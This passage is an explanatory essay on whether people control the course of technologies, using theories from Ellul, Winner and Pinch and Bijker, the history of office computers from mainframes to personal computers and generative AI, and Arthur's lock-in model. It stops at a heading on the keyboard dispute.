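# Human control over the course of technology, with the spread of computers as the test case

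## What it means to control the course of a technology

Historians, sociologists and philosophers study the control of technology. Their central question is whether people, firms and governments have ever decided which technologies spread, in what form and for what use, or have mostly adjusted to machines that arrived anyway. The computer is a good test case. In the 1950s a large company might own one or two, run by a specialist department that decided who could use them and for what. Computers are now used in nearly all office work and much of daily life, and generative AI (software that produces text, images and program code on request) is spreading through the same offices. People made decisions at every step, but it is much less obvious how far those decisions determined the outcome.

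Control over a technology is hard to judge partly because the word "control" can refer to different decisions by different people. People control computers in the sense that they designed them, paid for them and can switch them off. But nobody decided that a person should need a computer to apply for a job or book a doctor's appointment, so people did not control that outcome.

### Stages, controllers and tests

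A *technological trajectory* is the path a technology takes. It helps to divide it into five stages:

- **Invention:** whether anyone develops the thing at all.
- **Adoption:** who takes it up, and when. *Diffusion* is adoption across a population, the spread of a technology from its first users to most of those who could use it.
- **Form:** which of several possible designs people end up with.
- **Use:** what they do with it.
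- **Withdrawal:** whether they can give it up again.

The order is loose. Designs keep changing after people have bought them, and buyers find uses that the designers never thought of.

The controller might be an individual, an organisation such as a firm, a state, or humanity as a whole. No body acts for humanity, so the nearest thing to control by humanity would be an agreement among almost all states or a norm that people follow almost everywhere.

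Control over a trajectory, in the sense used from here on, is an ability with four parts, and each part gives a test:

1. The controller foresaw more than one way things could go.
2. The controller chose among them.
3. The choice took effect, so that events went differently than they would have gone without it.
4. The controller could revise the choice later.

Each test can be met to different degrees. The tests don't measure whether the outcome was good, since a government can knowingly choose a bad technology and a society can end up with a good one without anyone choosing it. *Steering* is any deliberate attempt to change a technology's trajectory, whether or not it succeeds, so a ban that everyone ignores counts as steering but not as control.

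Suppose the owner of a hardware shop compares two electronic tills, considers keeping the old cash register, and then replaces it with one of the tills within a week. By any reasonable standard, the owner controlled the adoption of the till, but had no control over its invention. Perhaps nobody else had much either, since a till combines a processor, a screen and a barcode reader that separate firms developed for separate reasons.

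The owner had only partial control over the till's form. The owner chose between two designs, but both logged every sale by the minute and by cashier, because the manufacturers had settled on that before the owner started looking. Nobody hid this, but the owner wasn't thinking about it. A year later the owner uses the log to compare how many items each cashier scans in an hour, and the cashiers hurry customers along. No one in the shop had this use in mind when the owner bought the till, so the first test fails. The fourth might still pass, since the owner could stop looking at the figures tomorrow. Withdrawal is harder. By the third year the accountant wants the till's files, the wholesaler uses them to restock the shelves, and the two newest cashiers have never balanced a drawer on paper. The owner is still free to throw the till out, but doing so would now cause disruption that it wouldn't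 have caused at the time of purchase.

The answers also depend on whose control is being considered. The cashiers had no say in the purchase and have a little say in the daily use. If the tax office now requires every till to keep a tamper-proof record of sales, and shops comply, the state gains control over the till's form and the owner loses some, so control at one level can reduce control at another. Thousands of other owners have bought tills for similar reasons, and shops in general have switched to electronic sales records. Each purchase could pass all four tests while the general shift passes none, because no one ever considered whether to accept or refuse the general shift.

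### Technology without a direction

*Technological determinism* is a family of views that hold that technology develops largely by its own logic and shapes society more than society shapes it. Critics use the label far more often than adherents do, and the writers closest to the position are usually more careful than the label suggests.

In a 1954 book later translated as *The Technological Society*, the French sociologist and lay theologian Jacques Ellul used the word "technique" for any method that people adopt for its efficiency, in administration and advertising as much as in engineering. Ellul argued that once people can measure which method yields the most, they no longer have a real choice. A manager still signs the order, but one who picks a less efficient method falls behind. Techniques also require one another, a feature Ellul called monism. The political theorist Langdon Winner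 develops that point in *Autonomous Technology* (1977) as the "technological imperative". Whoever wants cars must also have factories, repair shops, fuel supply and highways, so one choice commits people to a long series of further steps that they experience as necessities.

An obvious reply to Ellul is that efficiency always means efficiency at something, for somebody. A till that speeds up the queue may be a poor tool for a cashier who likes to talk to customers. If people disagree about what a tool is for, measurements can't settle which tool is best. Ellul's argument is therefore strongest where everyone concerned already accepts one measure, such as cost per unit or range of fire, and weaker in a kitchen or a school.

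Winner takes much from Ellul but does not adopt the word "determinism". Winner starts from Karl Marx's observation that every generation inherits machines and methods it did not choose. A generation could in principle review that inheritance and make new choices, but Winner says this hardly occurs to anyone. People adapt instead, and Winner distinguishes adapting from choosing. An owner chooses to build a fleet of supertankers, and engineers choose the design of the hulls. When one of the ships breaks up and covers a beach in oil, it makes little sense to tell the people on the beach that they chose the conditions that led to the spill.

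The most detailed case in Winner's discussion comes from the anthropologist Pertti Pelto, who studied the Skolt Lapps (a Sámi people) of the Sevettijärvi region in Finland. In the 1960s a schoolteacher brought in a snowmobile for fishing trips. Reindeer herders soon replaced their sleds and skis with snowmobiles, because the machines let them do the annual roundup in one operation. They stopped the old winter herding, which had kept people and animals in close contact. Tame reindeer went wild, and only squads of snowmobiles could round them up. The herds shrank, possibly because the chase strained pregnant females. Snowmobiles and fuel cost cash, so some families sold their animals and gave up herding, and within a few years a fairly equal community became unequal.

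On the four tests, the herders did well at adoption, because they knew the alternative from lifelong experience and made a choice. They did not foresee, and so did not choose, how the snowmobile would affect the herds or the relative standing of families. Revision failed first for those who lost out, because they no longer had a herd to return to. This is one small community, and the cause of the herds' decline is uncertain. Pelto found that neither "techno-economic determinism" nor a purely cultural explanation fitted, because individual differences strongly affected who came out ahead. Still, the case is a very good illustration of how a free and sensible decision can lead to a change that nobody decided on.

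Winner calls the general condition *technological drift*. Many technologies, each developed for narrow reasons, interact in ways that no person or institution anticipates, and few things short of a disaster can correct the result. Ordinary politics does little to help, because interest groups form around injuries that people can already see. By the time people know that a change has hurt them, it is already in place and they can only ask for compensation.

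Drift is a claim about foresight, and Winner partly supplies an objection to it. Writers since Solon of Athens have complained that no one who begins an action can tell where it will end. If control required knowing every consequence, nobody would ever have controlled anything, and computers would be no different from any other undertaking. The first test therefore requires only that the controller saw the main alternatives, including some that turned out to matter.

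Winner also distinguishes the effects of a technology that nobody could have predicted from those that people could easily have predicted and limited but did not, such as rising noise in cities. Winner calls the second kind "not not intended", since the original plan contained nothing to prevent them, and thinks this is close to a policy. People expect a new technology to do more than its makers have in mind, hope for the extra benefits, and put up with the extra harms. On this account, planning in advance exactly what the computer would change would have gone against normal practice. Winner calls this arrangement a "voluntary determinism", in which people follow a drift that they could interrupt.

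Nine years later, Winner's emphasis had shifted from technological drift to the people who go along with it. *The Whale and the Reactor* (Winner, 1986) rejects determinism as too sweeping, because it does little justice to the real choices that arise during technical change. Winner prefers the term *technological somnambulism*, or sleepwalking. People judge a device on the narrow grounds of whether it works, is profitable and is convenient, and find out afterwards that they have rearranged their lives around it, as if they had signed a contract before learning its terms. Winner blames faith in progress and the habit of thinking of tools as things people pick up, use and put down. Television is a counterexample to that way of thinking, because people who turn off their sets still live in a society whose conversation, childcare and evenings revolve around it.

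If technology were a force with its own direction, nobody could control it, and there would be no point in asking who did. The comparison to sleepwalking allows for control, because a sleepwalker can wake up. Winner's earlier book quotes the economist Robert Heilbroner, who similarly treats determinism as the problem of a particular epoch, in which technical change has been unleashed while the agencies that might guide it remain rudimentary. Both views leave open whether anyone could build better agencies. Both also leave the evidence hard to interpret, because a society that cannot control technology looks much the same from outside as one that has never tried.

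### The bicycle and the people around it

In the 1980s, sociologists also challenged determinism by studying how particular objects got their shape. The *social construction of technology* is the view that social groups and their conflicts determine what form a technology takes and what it is for. Its founding statement is Pinch and Bijker's article *The Social Construction of Facts and Artefacts* (1984), which uses the bicycle as its main technical example.

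Pinch and Bijker argue that the bicycle's development looks linear only in hindsight. The usual history runs from the high-wheeled "Ordinary" of the 1870s, later nicknamed the penny-farthing, to the low machine with two equal wheels that people ride today. But in the years around 1880 a rider could also consider the Xtraordinary (1878), the Facile (1879) or, a little later, the Club Safety (1885). Contemporaries regarded such machines as serious rivals, and manufacturers put some of them into commercial production. Lawson's Bicyclette, an important step towards the modern bicycle in the linear history, failed commercially. Pinch and Bijker therefore describe development as variation followed by selection, and ask why only some variants survived.

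They answer in terms of relevant social groups, each of which shares one understanding of the object. Something counts as a problem with a bicycle only if it is a problem for some group. A high front wheel suited young athletic riders, but convention held that women should not ride such a bicycle at all. In 1885 a magazine advised a young lady that cycling was not sinful in itself and might be excusable if she had no other way to get to church. Another group, the anti-cyclists, threw stones at riders and pushed sticks into their wheels. In *The Social Construction of Technology*, Klein and Kleinman (2002) clearly explain the vocabulary that grew out of this approach. *Interpretive flexibility* means that the same technical possibilities allow several designs, so a different design could have won. *Closure* is the point at which the relevant groups stop seeing a problem and the design settles.

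Closure can come without solving the problem that started the argument. The university course notes *The Social Construction* summarise the standard example, the air-filled tyre. Dunlop offered the tyre as a cure for vibration, but few people liked it. It was ugly and awkward to engineer, and sporting cyclists did not mind vibration. Racers adopted it when it turned out to be fast, and after 1898 the air tyre and the diamond-shaped frame were standard features of the bicycle.

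This is strong evidence against determinism about form, because the materials and mechanics of the 1880s did not dictate one bicycle. The study shows that there were alternatives, which is a precondition of the first test, and that people's preferences had effects, which partly meets the third. But it does not show that anyone surveyed the alternatives and chose among them, so it is not evidence that people were in control. Dunlop wanted comfort and the racers wanted speed, and together they set a standard for people who were in neither group. An outcome can depend entirely on human decisions without anyone having chosen it, so social construction and drift are more compatible than their supporters tend to suggest.

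Within sociology, Klein and Kleinman make a related objection, that the approach treats society as a set of groups with roughly equal standing, all of them present when the design takes shape. Some groups are left out of the design process, and the recommended method makes them easy to miss, since the researcher asks a few participants who else mattered, then asks those people, and so on. Bijker's own later history of the bicycle gave manufacturers a much larger part than the 1984 article had, which suggests that the list of groups depends on whom the researcher asks first. The approach also does not explain well why one group's idea of the object prevails over another's. Klein and Kleinman say this requires an account of power: who holds the patents, who has the money, and what rules all the groups follow. In *The Social Construction of Mountain Bikes* (1993), Rosen similarly objects that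 the theory does too little to identify the relevant groups and separates the development of the object from its wider social setting.

This criticism matters a lot for the question of control. It is true that society shaped the bicycle, but we can learn very little from that about whether a woman in 1885 had any part in shaping it. This is a reason to specify who had control in each case.

### Both sides right, at different distances

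Social constructionists mostly study one object in one or two countries over a couple of decades, whereas Ellul wrote about civilisations. Brey (2003) identified this mismatch as a general obstacle, because studies of technology examine particular groups and devices, theories of modernity examine whole societies, and it is difficult to connect the two levels.

In 2015 the political scientist Allan Dafoe proposed that people stop using "technological determinism" as an insult and use it instead for claims that put more weight on two tendencies. These are autonomy, the tendency of technology to develop largely independently of what anyone wants, and social shaping, its tendency to change how people live. A person can accept either without the other. The Skolt case is good evidence for social shaping but rather poor evidence for autonomy, since a schoolteacher and some herders brought the machine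 in on purpose.

Dafoe then argued that determinists and constructivists can each be right under certain conditions, the most important being the scale of analysis. Over a few years, a close observer sees people arguing, improvising and choosing, and sees that events could have gone differently. Over a long period and many societies, much of that variety disappears. Dafoe's explanation is that economic and military competition eliminates societies and firms whose choices make them less competitive. In the shop example, the owner decides which till stands on which counter and could easily have chosen differently, but whether shops in general end up with electronic sales records probably did not depend on any one owner.

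This proposal seems right as far as it goes, and it explains why the two camps have so often argued about different things. But it settles less than it appears to, because "scale" covers several things: the length of time, the number of people, and how finely one describes the outcome. "Shops keep electronic records" is a coarse description that many histories would satisfy. "Shops keep records that rank cashiers by speed" is a finer one, and it may matter more to the people at the tills. A determinist can nearly always win the argument by describing the outcome coarsely enough, and a constructivist can do so by describing it finely enough. Small choices also sometimes change large outcomes, as when an early design becomes the standard that everyone later has to use. Under this proposal, then, a historian has to state the scale before claiming that anyone was or wasn't in control. Judging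 how strong competition is in a given case still requires evidence.

### What would count as evidence

Much of the evidence people offer for control is weak. A company's computer policy or a government committee is evidence of steering at most. Varied designs show that alternatives existed, and satisfied users show that the outcome was acceptable to them, but neither shows that anyone controlled the technology's course. Unforeseen consequences don't prove that control was absent, since every action has some.

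Better evidence for control would be a record, from before the technology spread, of someone weighing real alternatives. The outcome would then have to match their choice and differ from what happened in similar places where no one made that choice. This comparison matters most. If a state bans a machine that nobody wants, the machine's rarity there is almost no evidence of control. The evidence is stronger when the choice went against profit, convenience or military advantage and still held. It is stronger still when a firm or country adopted a technology, changed its mind, and got rid of it with losses it could bear.

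Evidence against control would include the same outcome appearing under owners, laws and governments with different aims. It would also include rules that the people in charge wrote and everyone else worked around, and forecasts in which those same people were badly wrong about the effects of their own decisions. The clearest sign would be a harm that most of those affected recognised and tried to end without success. Where nobody tried, as with the noise in Winner's cities, the fourth test has no result, because a historian can't tell whether an attempt would have succeeded.

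## How computers entered offices and who decided

Companies left good records of how they acquired their first computers, because the machines cost so much that someone had to justify them in writing. In the mid-1950s, the hardware for an installation built around one large computer, of the kind later called a mainframe, cost about $2 million. If anyone controlled the arrival of computers in offices, these purchases are the most likely place to find evidence of that control.

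### Purchase from the top

In 1954 General Electric was running its payroll on a Univac, the first computer that an American company installed mainly for administration. By February 1955 IBM had orders for 99 large business computers, but it had delivered very few, and almost none of those were doing useful work yet. Two years later, half of the firms with more than 5,000 office workers in one survey had at least one large computer.

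Computer manufacturers deliberately sold to each company's senior executives, because office managers had no authority to spend that much. At a 1954 round table, an executive of one computer company said its salespeople would not talk to anybody below the controller, the officer in charge of the accounts.

Companies interested in a computer usually ordered a *feasibility study*. A small team estimated how many clerks and punched-card machines (the electromechanical sorters and tabulators that already did much routine paperwork) the computer would replace. The team compared the savings with the cost of renting and programming the computer, then recommended for or against it. In principle, this is close to an ideal case of control, because the company had a written comparison before it spent the money.

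In practice the teams lacked the information they needed. Their estimates of how long a job would run were sometimes wrong by a factor of ten, and they often treated programming as a one-off expense when it was a permanent and growing one. A well-researched 1956 calculation showed that buying a computer would pay off if it stayed useful for ten years, but that neither buying nor renting would if it lasted only five. Transistor machines made that generation of computers obsolete by the end of the decade. The studies also tended to assume that most clerks in an automated area would go, when in fact between none and a quarter did.

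The teams were not neutral either. Their members spent months learning about computers and could expect a good position in the new department if the company got one. Executives mostly asked them whether to get a computer. They seldom asked how to improve the paperwork, which better procedures or better use of the punched-card machines might have done more cheaply. John Dearden, a prominent sceptic, thought that in many companies the only real decision was to authorise the study, since the project was then nearly impossible to stop.

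Executives could have waited to buy computers, since there is little evidence that companies that held off until about 1960 suffered for it. Computer enthusiasts had told them otherwise, claiming that the first firm in each industry to computerise would leave the others behind. Dafoe expects competition to remove this sort of choice in the long run, but it does not seem to have forced the early purchases, although fear of it probably encouraged them. Executives seem to have had real control over adoption, but they exercised it on poor information.

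Control over how computers were used ended up lower in the company. Enthusiasts had promised that computers would transform management, but as delivery approached, companies needed immediate work for the machine. They mostly gave it payroll, stock control and similar jobs that punched-card machines already did, and many of the punched-card staff moved to running it. IBM encouraged this by selling both kinds of machine as "data processing" equipment. By 1958 the data processing department had a standard form, which changed only slowly over the next 20 years.

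Most other people in the company could use a computer only through this department. A marketing manager who wanted a new report had to ask for it and wait while analysts and programmers prepared the job. One consultant's first rule for organising such a department was to keep even the programmers out of the machine room.

### Purchase from below

By 1980 a manager could buy a usable desktop computer for a few thousand dollars. Business Week's *Discovering a vast potential market* (1980) describes how these machines entered large companies. Robert Wickham, a market researcher, estimated that a third of the 750,000 personal computers shipped so far had gone to private offices. His figure is rough and his business was this market, but manufacturers had also noticed the office use, though only that year. They had been selling to hobbyists, households and small firms. Many professionals had bought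 a computer supposedly for home, found it most useful for their job, and taken it to work.

A middle manager at a West Coast film studio, whose department had suddenly doubled in size, had waited six months for the data processing staff to write a program to track work in progress. The manager finally spent $2,500 of personal money on an Apple computer and software. The result was less sophisticated than what data processing would have produced, the manager admitted, "but it works". The manager then bought two more Apples with company money.

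Software gave other managers a reason to do the same. VisiCalc, released in 1979, put an accountant's spreadsheet on a screen, so a user could change one number and see the totals update. It had sold well over 25,000 copies by the end of 1980, and analysts thought it alone accounted for perhaps 20,000 sales of Apple computers. Recalculating a budget, which took an evening by hand, now took minutes and did not require a programmer.

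Before personal computers, companies in effect controlled computing by controlling spending. Every computer cost enough to need an executive's signature, so anyone who wanted one had to explain why. Personal computers fell below the existing spending limit, so managers could pay for them out of departmental budgets, and the purchases were easy to miss.

Data processing managers still wanted authority over all computing in the company. Business Week reported that, to avoid a confrontation, many managers in other departments wrote "electronic typewriters" or simply "office equipment" on purchase orders for computers. INPUT (1981), a market research firm, thought that user-run systems might well be the most economical choice, but that most likely neither the data processing staff nor a steering committee had reviewed them. It added that companies could not easily total their departments' spending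 on information systems.

Laudon (1985), in *From PC's to Managerial Workstations*, put a complete personal computer installation at about $5,000, plus $5,000 to $20,000 a year for maintenance, training and operating time. One of the world's largest brokerage firms had more than 20,000 machines on order, at a cost of about $100 million. Laudon called it nonsense to argue that a personal computer was just another piece of office equipment, like a desk or a telephone, and needed no special management. That seems right as far as cost is concerned, since a company that would have spent months studying a $2 million mainframe could spend many times as much on small machines without anyone considering the total.

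Most people in information management had expected microcomputers for years, but the machines' arrival in late 1981 still surprised many of them, according to the preface to the National Research Council's *Managing Microcomputers in Large Organizations* (1985), a volume that grew out of a forum of executives in late 1983. It seems they had not foreseen that other people would buy the machines without asking them. In the same volume, Sisson argues in *Managing Microcomputers and End-User Computing* that personal computing was predictable in a country that prefers cars to public transport, but that most data processing professionals failed to forecast it because their own expertise got in the way.

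The best figures on how much these departments knew come from Data Decisions' *Micros At Big Firms*, a survey published in February 1984. Data Decisions wrote to data processing managers at 2,000 organisations and heard back from about half. The sites had over 1,900 employees on average, and 82% of the managers reported personal computers in use. Only 25% thought they knew where all of them were. Another 33% could account for most and 21% for some, while 8% weren't sure whether there were any. Where other departments had personal computers, 43% of managers said those departments always paid for them, and another 24% said they usually did.

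Data processing managers were less hostile than the stories of disguised purchase orders suggest. In the survey, 59% favoured the use of personal computers by other staff and 34% were somewhat favourable. Many had long backlogs of requests and were glad to lose the small ones. They also said they had influence over purchases. 47% credited their department with a great deal of influence over which machines others bought, while 36% said the same of the buying department's manager. This reported influence is consistent with the stories of disguised orders if managers had influence only over the purchases they heard about.

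Individual managers who bought computers themselves had strong control over the outcome. The film studio manager knew the alternative well, having waited six months for it, and the purchase had the intended effect. The company as a whole had only weak control, because no one had decided to transfer control of the machines away from data processing managers. Blank's *Introduction*, an overview of what small computers would mean for large organisations, notes that financial analysts and others outside data processing were now partly directing the use of the machines, and that this threatened what those managers regarded as their right and responsibility.

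### How companies tried to regain control

Seabrook (1984), in *Managing the Microcomputer in Business*, gives a much more orderly picture. Seabrook, who worked for the British consultancy Butler Cox, studied 38 large organisations, 26 in the United Kingdom and the rest in France, the Netherlands and Sweden. All 38 had a standard machine or a list of preferred ones. In all but seven, the central computing department had the final say on the type of machine. Most had adopted a policy between mid-1981 and mid-1982, before the machines arrived in large numbers.

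Europe might have been different for several reasons. Relative to salaries, a computer cost users about three times as much in Europe as in the United States. American managers were also more willing to buy their own equipment, and had retail computer stores to buy it from. Part of the contrast may come from the sources. Seabrook interviewed people at the European firms but relied on published articles for the United States, and the trade press tends to report the disorderly cases.

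However, the European departments controlled less than this suggests, because users still took the initiative in most of the organisations. A user made the case for a computer to whoever held the budget, sometimes with what one firm called "creative accounting". Once the money was approved, the computing department mostly checked that the machine was on the list. One interviewee said that the department received a "fait accompli". The department had a say in which computer users got, but users decided whether to have one. By 1984 the machine chosen was increasingly the IBM PC, which 18 of the 38 organisations had made their only standard.

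Departments that could not give orders could still make it inconvenient to choose products they didn't recommend. Seabrook describes a method that one organisation called "soft control". A small support team, typically three or four people, helped users only with the recommended products. It also negotiated bulk discounts that a user buying alone could not get. This sort of persuasion worked remarkably well in the seven organisations whose departments had no final say.

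CIGNA, an American insurance group with over 40,000 staff, had been doing something similar since the 1970s. *Control Through Persuasion*, by Loren, who ran the systems division, describes how employees then began renting time on other companies' computers. A CIGNA support group encouraged this, watched what people used, and then set up an internal service priced so that outside spending was hard to justify. When personal computers came, the same group offered demonstrations and advice, and later a catalogue of approved products and compulsory training. Loren is candid about the purpose: staff came to depend on the group's guidance, which Loren calls "technology handcuffs", and this let the company steer them in the direction it wanted.

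According to Conrad, in *Regaining Control Through Centralized Action*, US Air Force units had bought all kinds of small computers with whatever money they could find, and were using what were really home computers in critical areas of national defence. Some machines belonged to individuals, who took them when they moved to another post. Conrad, then a senior official, stopped approving purchases for almost a year. A council of about 33 people drew up requirements, 32 proposals came in, and in October 1983 the Air Force signed a contract with Zenith Data Systems at roughly 55% below retail price. Conrad estimated the saving at $36 million.

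The civilian side of the federal government also considered a moratorium but rejected it. Kline reports in *Managed Innovation* that federal employees were bringing in their own equipment without waiting for guidance, and that auditors had described personal computer use as a runaway condition. A group at the General Services Administration, which manages government purchasing and property, decided instead to let people continue while they learned. It also asked executives from private companies how they handled the problem. About half had tight controls and half had loose ones, and some wished they could start again with more control.

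The accounts from CIGNA, the Air Force and the General Services Administration come from people who ran the programmes and had reason to present them well. Even so, they are fairly convincing evidence that a determined organisation could regain control over which machine people used, what it cost and what training came with it. The Air Force case is the strongest, because the ban went against what its units wanted and official approvals stopped. But Conrad imposed the ban in order to buy better and more cheaply, and none of the three organisations tried to keep computers out. Sisson compares refusing someone a microcomputer to refusing them a car, which is unthinkable in a country that struggles to keep even drunk people from driving. If most executives felt the same way, they never tested whether they could have refused.

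### Purchase by government order

In the United States, the federal government pushed doctors and hospitals to computerise their patient records. The Health Information Technology for Economic and Clinical Health Act, or HITECH, became law in February 2009 as part of that year's economic stimulus. It offered payments to hospitals and doctors who made "meaningful use" of certified electronic health records. A doctor could receive up to $44,000 through Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older people, and from 2015 Medicare paid lower fees to doctors who did not comply. The pressure was financial, since a doctor could still keep paper records and accept less money.

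According to federal figures, the share of general hospitals with a basic electronic record system rose from about 9% in 2008 to 84% in 2015. Over the same years, the share of office-based doctors with any electronic system rose from 42% to 87%.

Such a rise could have happened anyway, as computers became cheaper and younger doctors expected them. In 2017 the health policy researchers Julia Adler-Milstein and Ashish Jha tested this by comparing hospitals that were eligible for the payments with hospitals that were not, such as psychiatric and rehabilitation hospitals. Adoption among eligible hospitals rose by 3.2 percentage points a year before the payments began and by 14.2 points a year afterwards. Among ineligible hospitals, the yearly rise went from 0.1 points to 3.3. The comparison is imperfect because the two groups differ in other ways, but it is better evidence of control over adoption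 than anything in the history of the mainframe or the personal computer, because it includes similar hospitals that were not offered the payments.

This control belonged to the government, however. Congress decided that medical records should be electronic, and federal regulators specified much of what a certified system had to do. Hospital executives picked a supplier. An individual doctor in a large hospital had little say in these decisions but had to work with the result.

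In a 2016 study by Christine Sinsky and colleagues, observers followed 57 doctors in four specialties for 430 hours. During the office day, the doctors spent 27% of their time face to face with patients and 49% on electronic records and desk work. Twenty-one of them also kept diaries after hours and reported another one to two hours of work each night, most of it on records. The study did not include doctors who used paper records, which also take time, so it cannot show how much of the burden came from HITECH, or from computers at all. But Congress did not pass the Act to have doctors spend nearly two hours on records and desk work for every hour with patients. The government had much more control over whether doctors adopted electronic records than over how those records changed their working day.

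### How many workers used computers

The US Census Bureau began asking about computer use in 1984, in a supplement to its monthly survey of about 50,000 households. *Access Denied* (Kominski and Newburger, 1999) gives the results for employed adults up to 1997. The 2001 figure comes from that year's supplement, and the 2003 figure comes from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Computer use at work in 2003* (2005).

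| Year | Employed people who used a computer at work |
|---|---|
| 1984 | 24.6% |
| 1989 | 36.8% |
| 1993 | 45.8% |
| 1997 | 49.8% |
| 2001 | 53.5% |
| 2003 | 55.5% |

Age groups and definitions vary slightly between publications, but this changes the figures by less than a percentage point. Growth was fastest in the 1980s and had slowed considerably by the mid-1990s. One reason is that computer use was already near its limit in some occupations and had barely begun in others. NCES's *Percentage of workers, 18 years old and over, using computers* (2008), a table from the federal education statistics agency, shows that in 2003 about 81% of people in management, business and finance used a computer at work, as did 74% of those in office and administrative support. The share was 22% among workers who transported or moved goods and people, and 11% in farming, fishing and forestry.

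These figures count users, not who chose the computers. The 24.6% for 1984 includes people at terminals, the screens and keyboards connected to a mainframe, so managers who bought their own machines account for only part of it. Sisson gives 8.3 million terminals and 2.4 million microcomputers for the United States at about that time. Several people often shared one device, so these counts do not show exactly how many people used each type. But with more than three terminals for every microcomputer, most people who used a computer at work in 1984 were probably using one that their employer had bought centrally, even though managers buying their own machines had already broken the data processing department's monopoly.

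The later figures have a similar problem. In 2003, 61.8% of working women used a computer at work, compared with 49.9% of working men. The Bureau of Labor Statistics attributes this difference largely to the occupations women worked in, which included management and the professions but also sales and clerical jobs, where using a computer was usually part of the job.

### Generative AI

Generative AI has entered offices in much the same way as the personal computer, through employees' own decisions. Price had been the last practical check on the personal computer, but ChatGPT, the chatbot that OpenAI released in November 2022, was free. It also ran in a web browser, so employees could try it without having to disguise a purchase order.

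The economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming have run surveys that let them compare the spread of generative AI with the Census figures. In late 2024, 23% of employed Americans aged 18 to 64 had used generative AI for work in the previous week, and 9% used it every workday. The economists date each technology from its first mass-market product, using the IBM PC of 1981 for the personal computer. On that basis, they find that generative AI spread through workplaces about as fast as the personal computer had, and faster when they include use at home.

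The workplace comparison probably understates how fast generative AI has spread. Hundreds of thousands of personal computers were in use before 1981, many of them in offices, so 1981 is arguably too late a starting date. The 1984 figure also includes people who used mainframe terminals. But someone who asks a chatbot one question a week counts as a user, and this changes a job much less than spending the day at a terminal does. Frequent use has grown more slowly than use of any kind. Gallup surveyed more than 22,000 American workers in autumn 2025 and reported in January 2026 that nearly half used AI at work at least a few times a year, about a quarter at least a few times a week, and 12% every day.

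Much of this use has happened without the employer's approval. In a 2024 survey of 31,000 people by Microsoft and LinkedIn, 78% of those who used AI at work said they brought their own tools. Some of them may have had permission, and Microsoft sells AI to employers who worry about unapproved use. A 2025 study by the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG, covering about 48,000 people in 47 countries, measured unapproved use more directly. Nearly half of the employees who used AI at work said they had broken company policy in doing so, for instance by putting company information into public tools, and 57% said they had hidden their use of AI or presented its output as their own work.

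Employers' main worry about chatbots is also an old one. In a 1984 Data Decisions survey, 40% of the managers named data security and control of sensitive information as a drawback of personal computers, more than named any other. The risk then was that someone would walk out with a floppy disk. With a public chatbot, information leaves the company through ordinary use. It is also harder to find out who is using one. A data processing manager could see a personal computer on a desk, but an employee can use a chatbot on a private phone, and blocking the website on the company's network does not prevent that.

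More recently, suppliers have also brought AI into offices by adding it to software that companies already rent. In January 2025 Google included its Gemini assistant in the business versions of its office software and raised the price. Companies on those plans got an AI system without ordering one, and its features stayed on unless an administrator switched them off.

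## How separate choices produce a result nobody chose

Congress decided that American hospitals should keep electronic records. Most other offices got computers without anyone deciding that they all should, or that the computers should all run the same programs. Economists have worked out fairly precisely how separate purchases can add up to an outcome that no buyer chose, and that most buyers sometimes dislike. A rival explanation is that somebody did choose the outcome, and had the money and organisation to get it.

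### Lock-in

A *network effect* occurs when a product's value to one user depends on how many others use it. A fax machine, for example, is useless to the only person who owns one. *Lock-in* occurs when earlier adoptions make it not worthwhile for any single adopter to switch, even to something better. In *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, Arthur (1983) showed how network effects can lead to lock-in, using a model that became famous when a revised version appeared in 1989.

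Arthur begins with an island where cars arrive all at once and drivers don't care which side of the road they use. At first they drive on both sides. Once a large enough majority happens to use one side, everyone else does too. A dog running into the road on the first morning might determine which side they end up using.

In the model itself, two products, A and B, compete for buyers who come along one at a time in random order. Each buyer's old machine has just worn out, so waiting is not an option. Half the buyers naturally prefer A and half prefer B. But a product is also worth more to a buyer the more people have already bought it, either because of a network effect or because the makers have learned from experience and improved it. Arthur writes the payoffs as letters. Suppose instead that each buyer values the favourite at 10 and the other product at 7, plus 1 for every earlier adopter:

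| | Value of A | Value of B |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer who prefers A | 10 + number of earlier A buyers | 7 + number of earlier B buyers |
| Buyer who prefers B | 7 + number of earlier A buyers | 10 + number of earlier B buyers |

At first everyone buys the favourite. Now suppose that five people have bought A and one has bought B. The next buyer prefers B, but B is worth 11 and A is worth 12, so this buyer takes A. So does everyone afterwards, whatever their taste, and A's lead can only grow. The market tips for good as soon as one product leads by 4. (At a lead of 3 the two products are worth the same to a fan of the one behind, who is assumed to stick with the favourite.)

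Until then, the lead goes up or down by one at random, as if each purchase were a coin toss. On average, it takes 16 purchases for either side to get four ahead and tip the market. By buying what they liked, these early buyers settle the matter for everyone who comes later, who might number a million.

An observer who knew everyone's tastes could work out the odds but not the winner. In the example, each product has an even chance of winning. But if the people who prefer A valued B at only 4, B would need a lead of 7 to convert them, while A would still need a lead of only 4 to convert the others. A would then win with probability 7/11, or about 64%.

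In this example, neither outcome is worse than the other, because everyone using A suits half the buyers badly and everyone using B would suit the other half just as badly. But the worse product can win when network benefits grow at different rates. Suppose all buyers are alike and value A at 10 and B at 7, but each earlier adopter adds 1 to the value of A and 2 to the value of B. Each buyer is perfectly informed about what is on offer and correctly chooses the product worth more to them at the time. The first buyer takes A, which makes A still more attractive to the second, and nobody ever buys B. If everyone had bought B instead, the total value to buyers would have been higher from the eighth buyer on. For 100 buyers, it would have been 10,600 instead of 5,950.

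This result is much cheaper to change early. At the start, a subsidy of slightly more than 4, split between the first two buyers, would have swung the whole market to B. After 100 people have bought A, the next buyer would need a subsidy of more than 103 to choose B, and that one purchase would not be enough to make later buyers follow. So the fourth test of control, the ability to revise a choice, is easy to pass early on. But at that point a government would have to know how fast each product's benefits will grow, and it usually can't.

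This result depends on Arthur's assumptions. No one owns the products, so no one can cut the price or sabotage a rival. Buyers consider only past adoptions. If they also cared about future ones, a widespread belief that A will win could be enough to make it win. Each new user also makes a product more valuable to the next buyer, without limit. If that benefit stopped growing after two adopters, it could never make up for the difference of 3 in taste, and both products would survive. Arthur notes that markets can be shared when benefits level off, so the model does not imply that every product with a network effect becomes a monopoly.

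### The keyboard dispute

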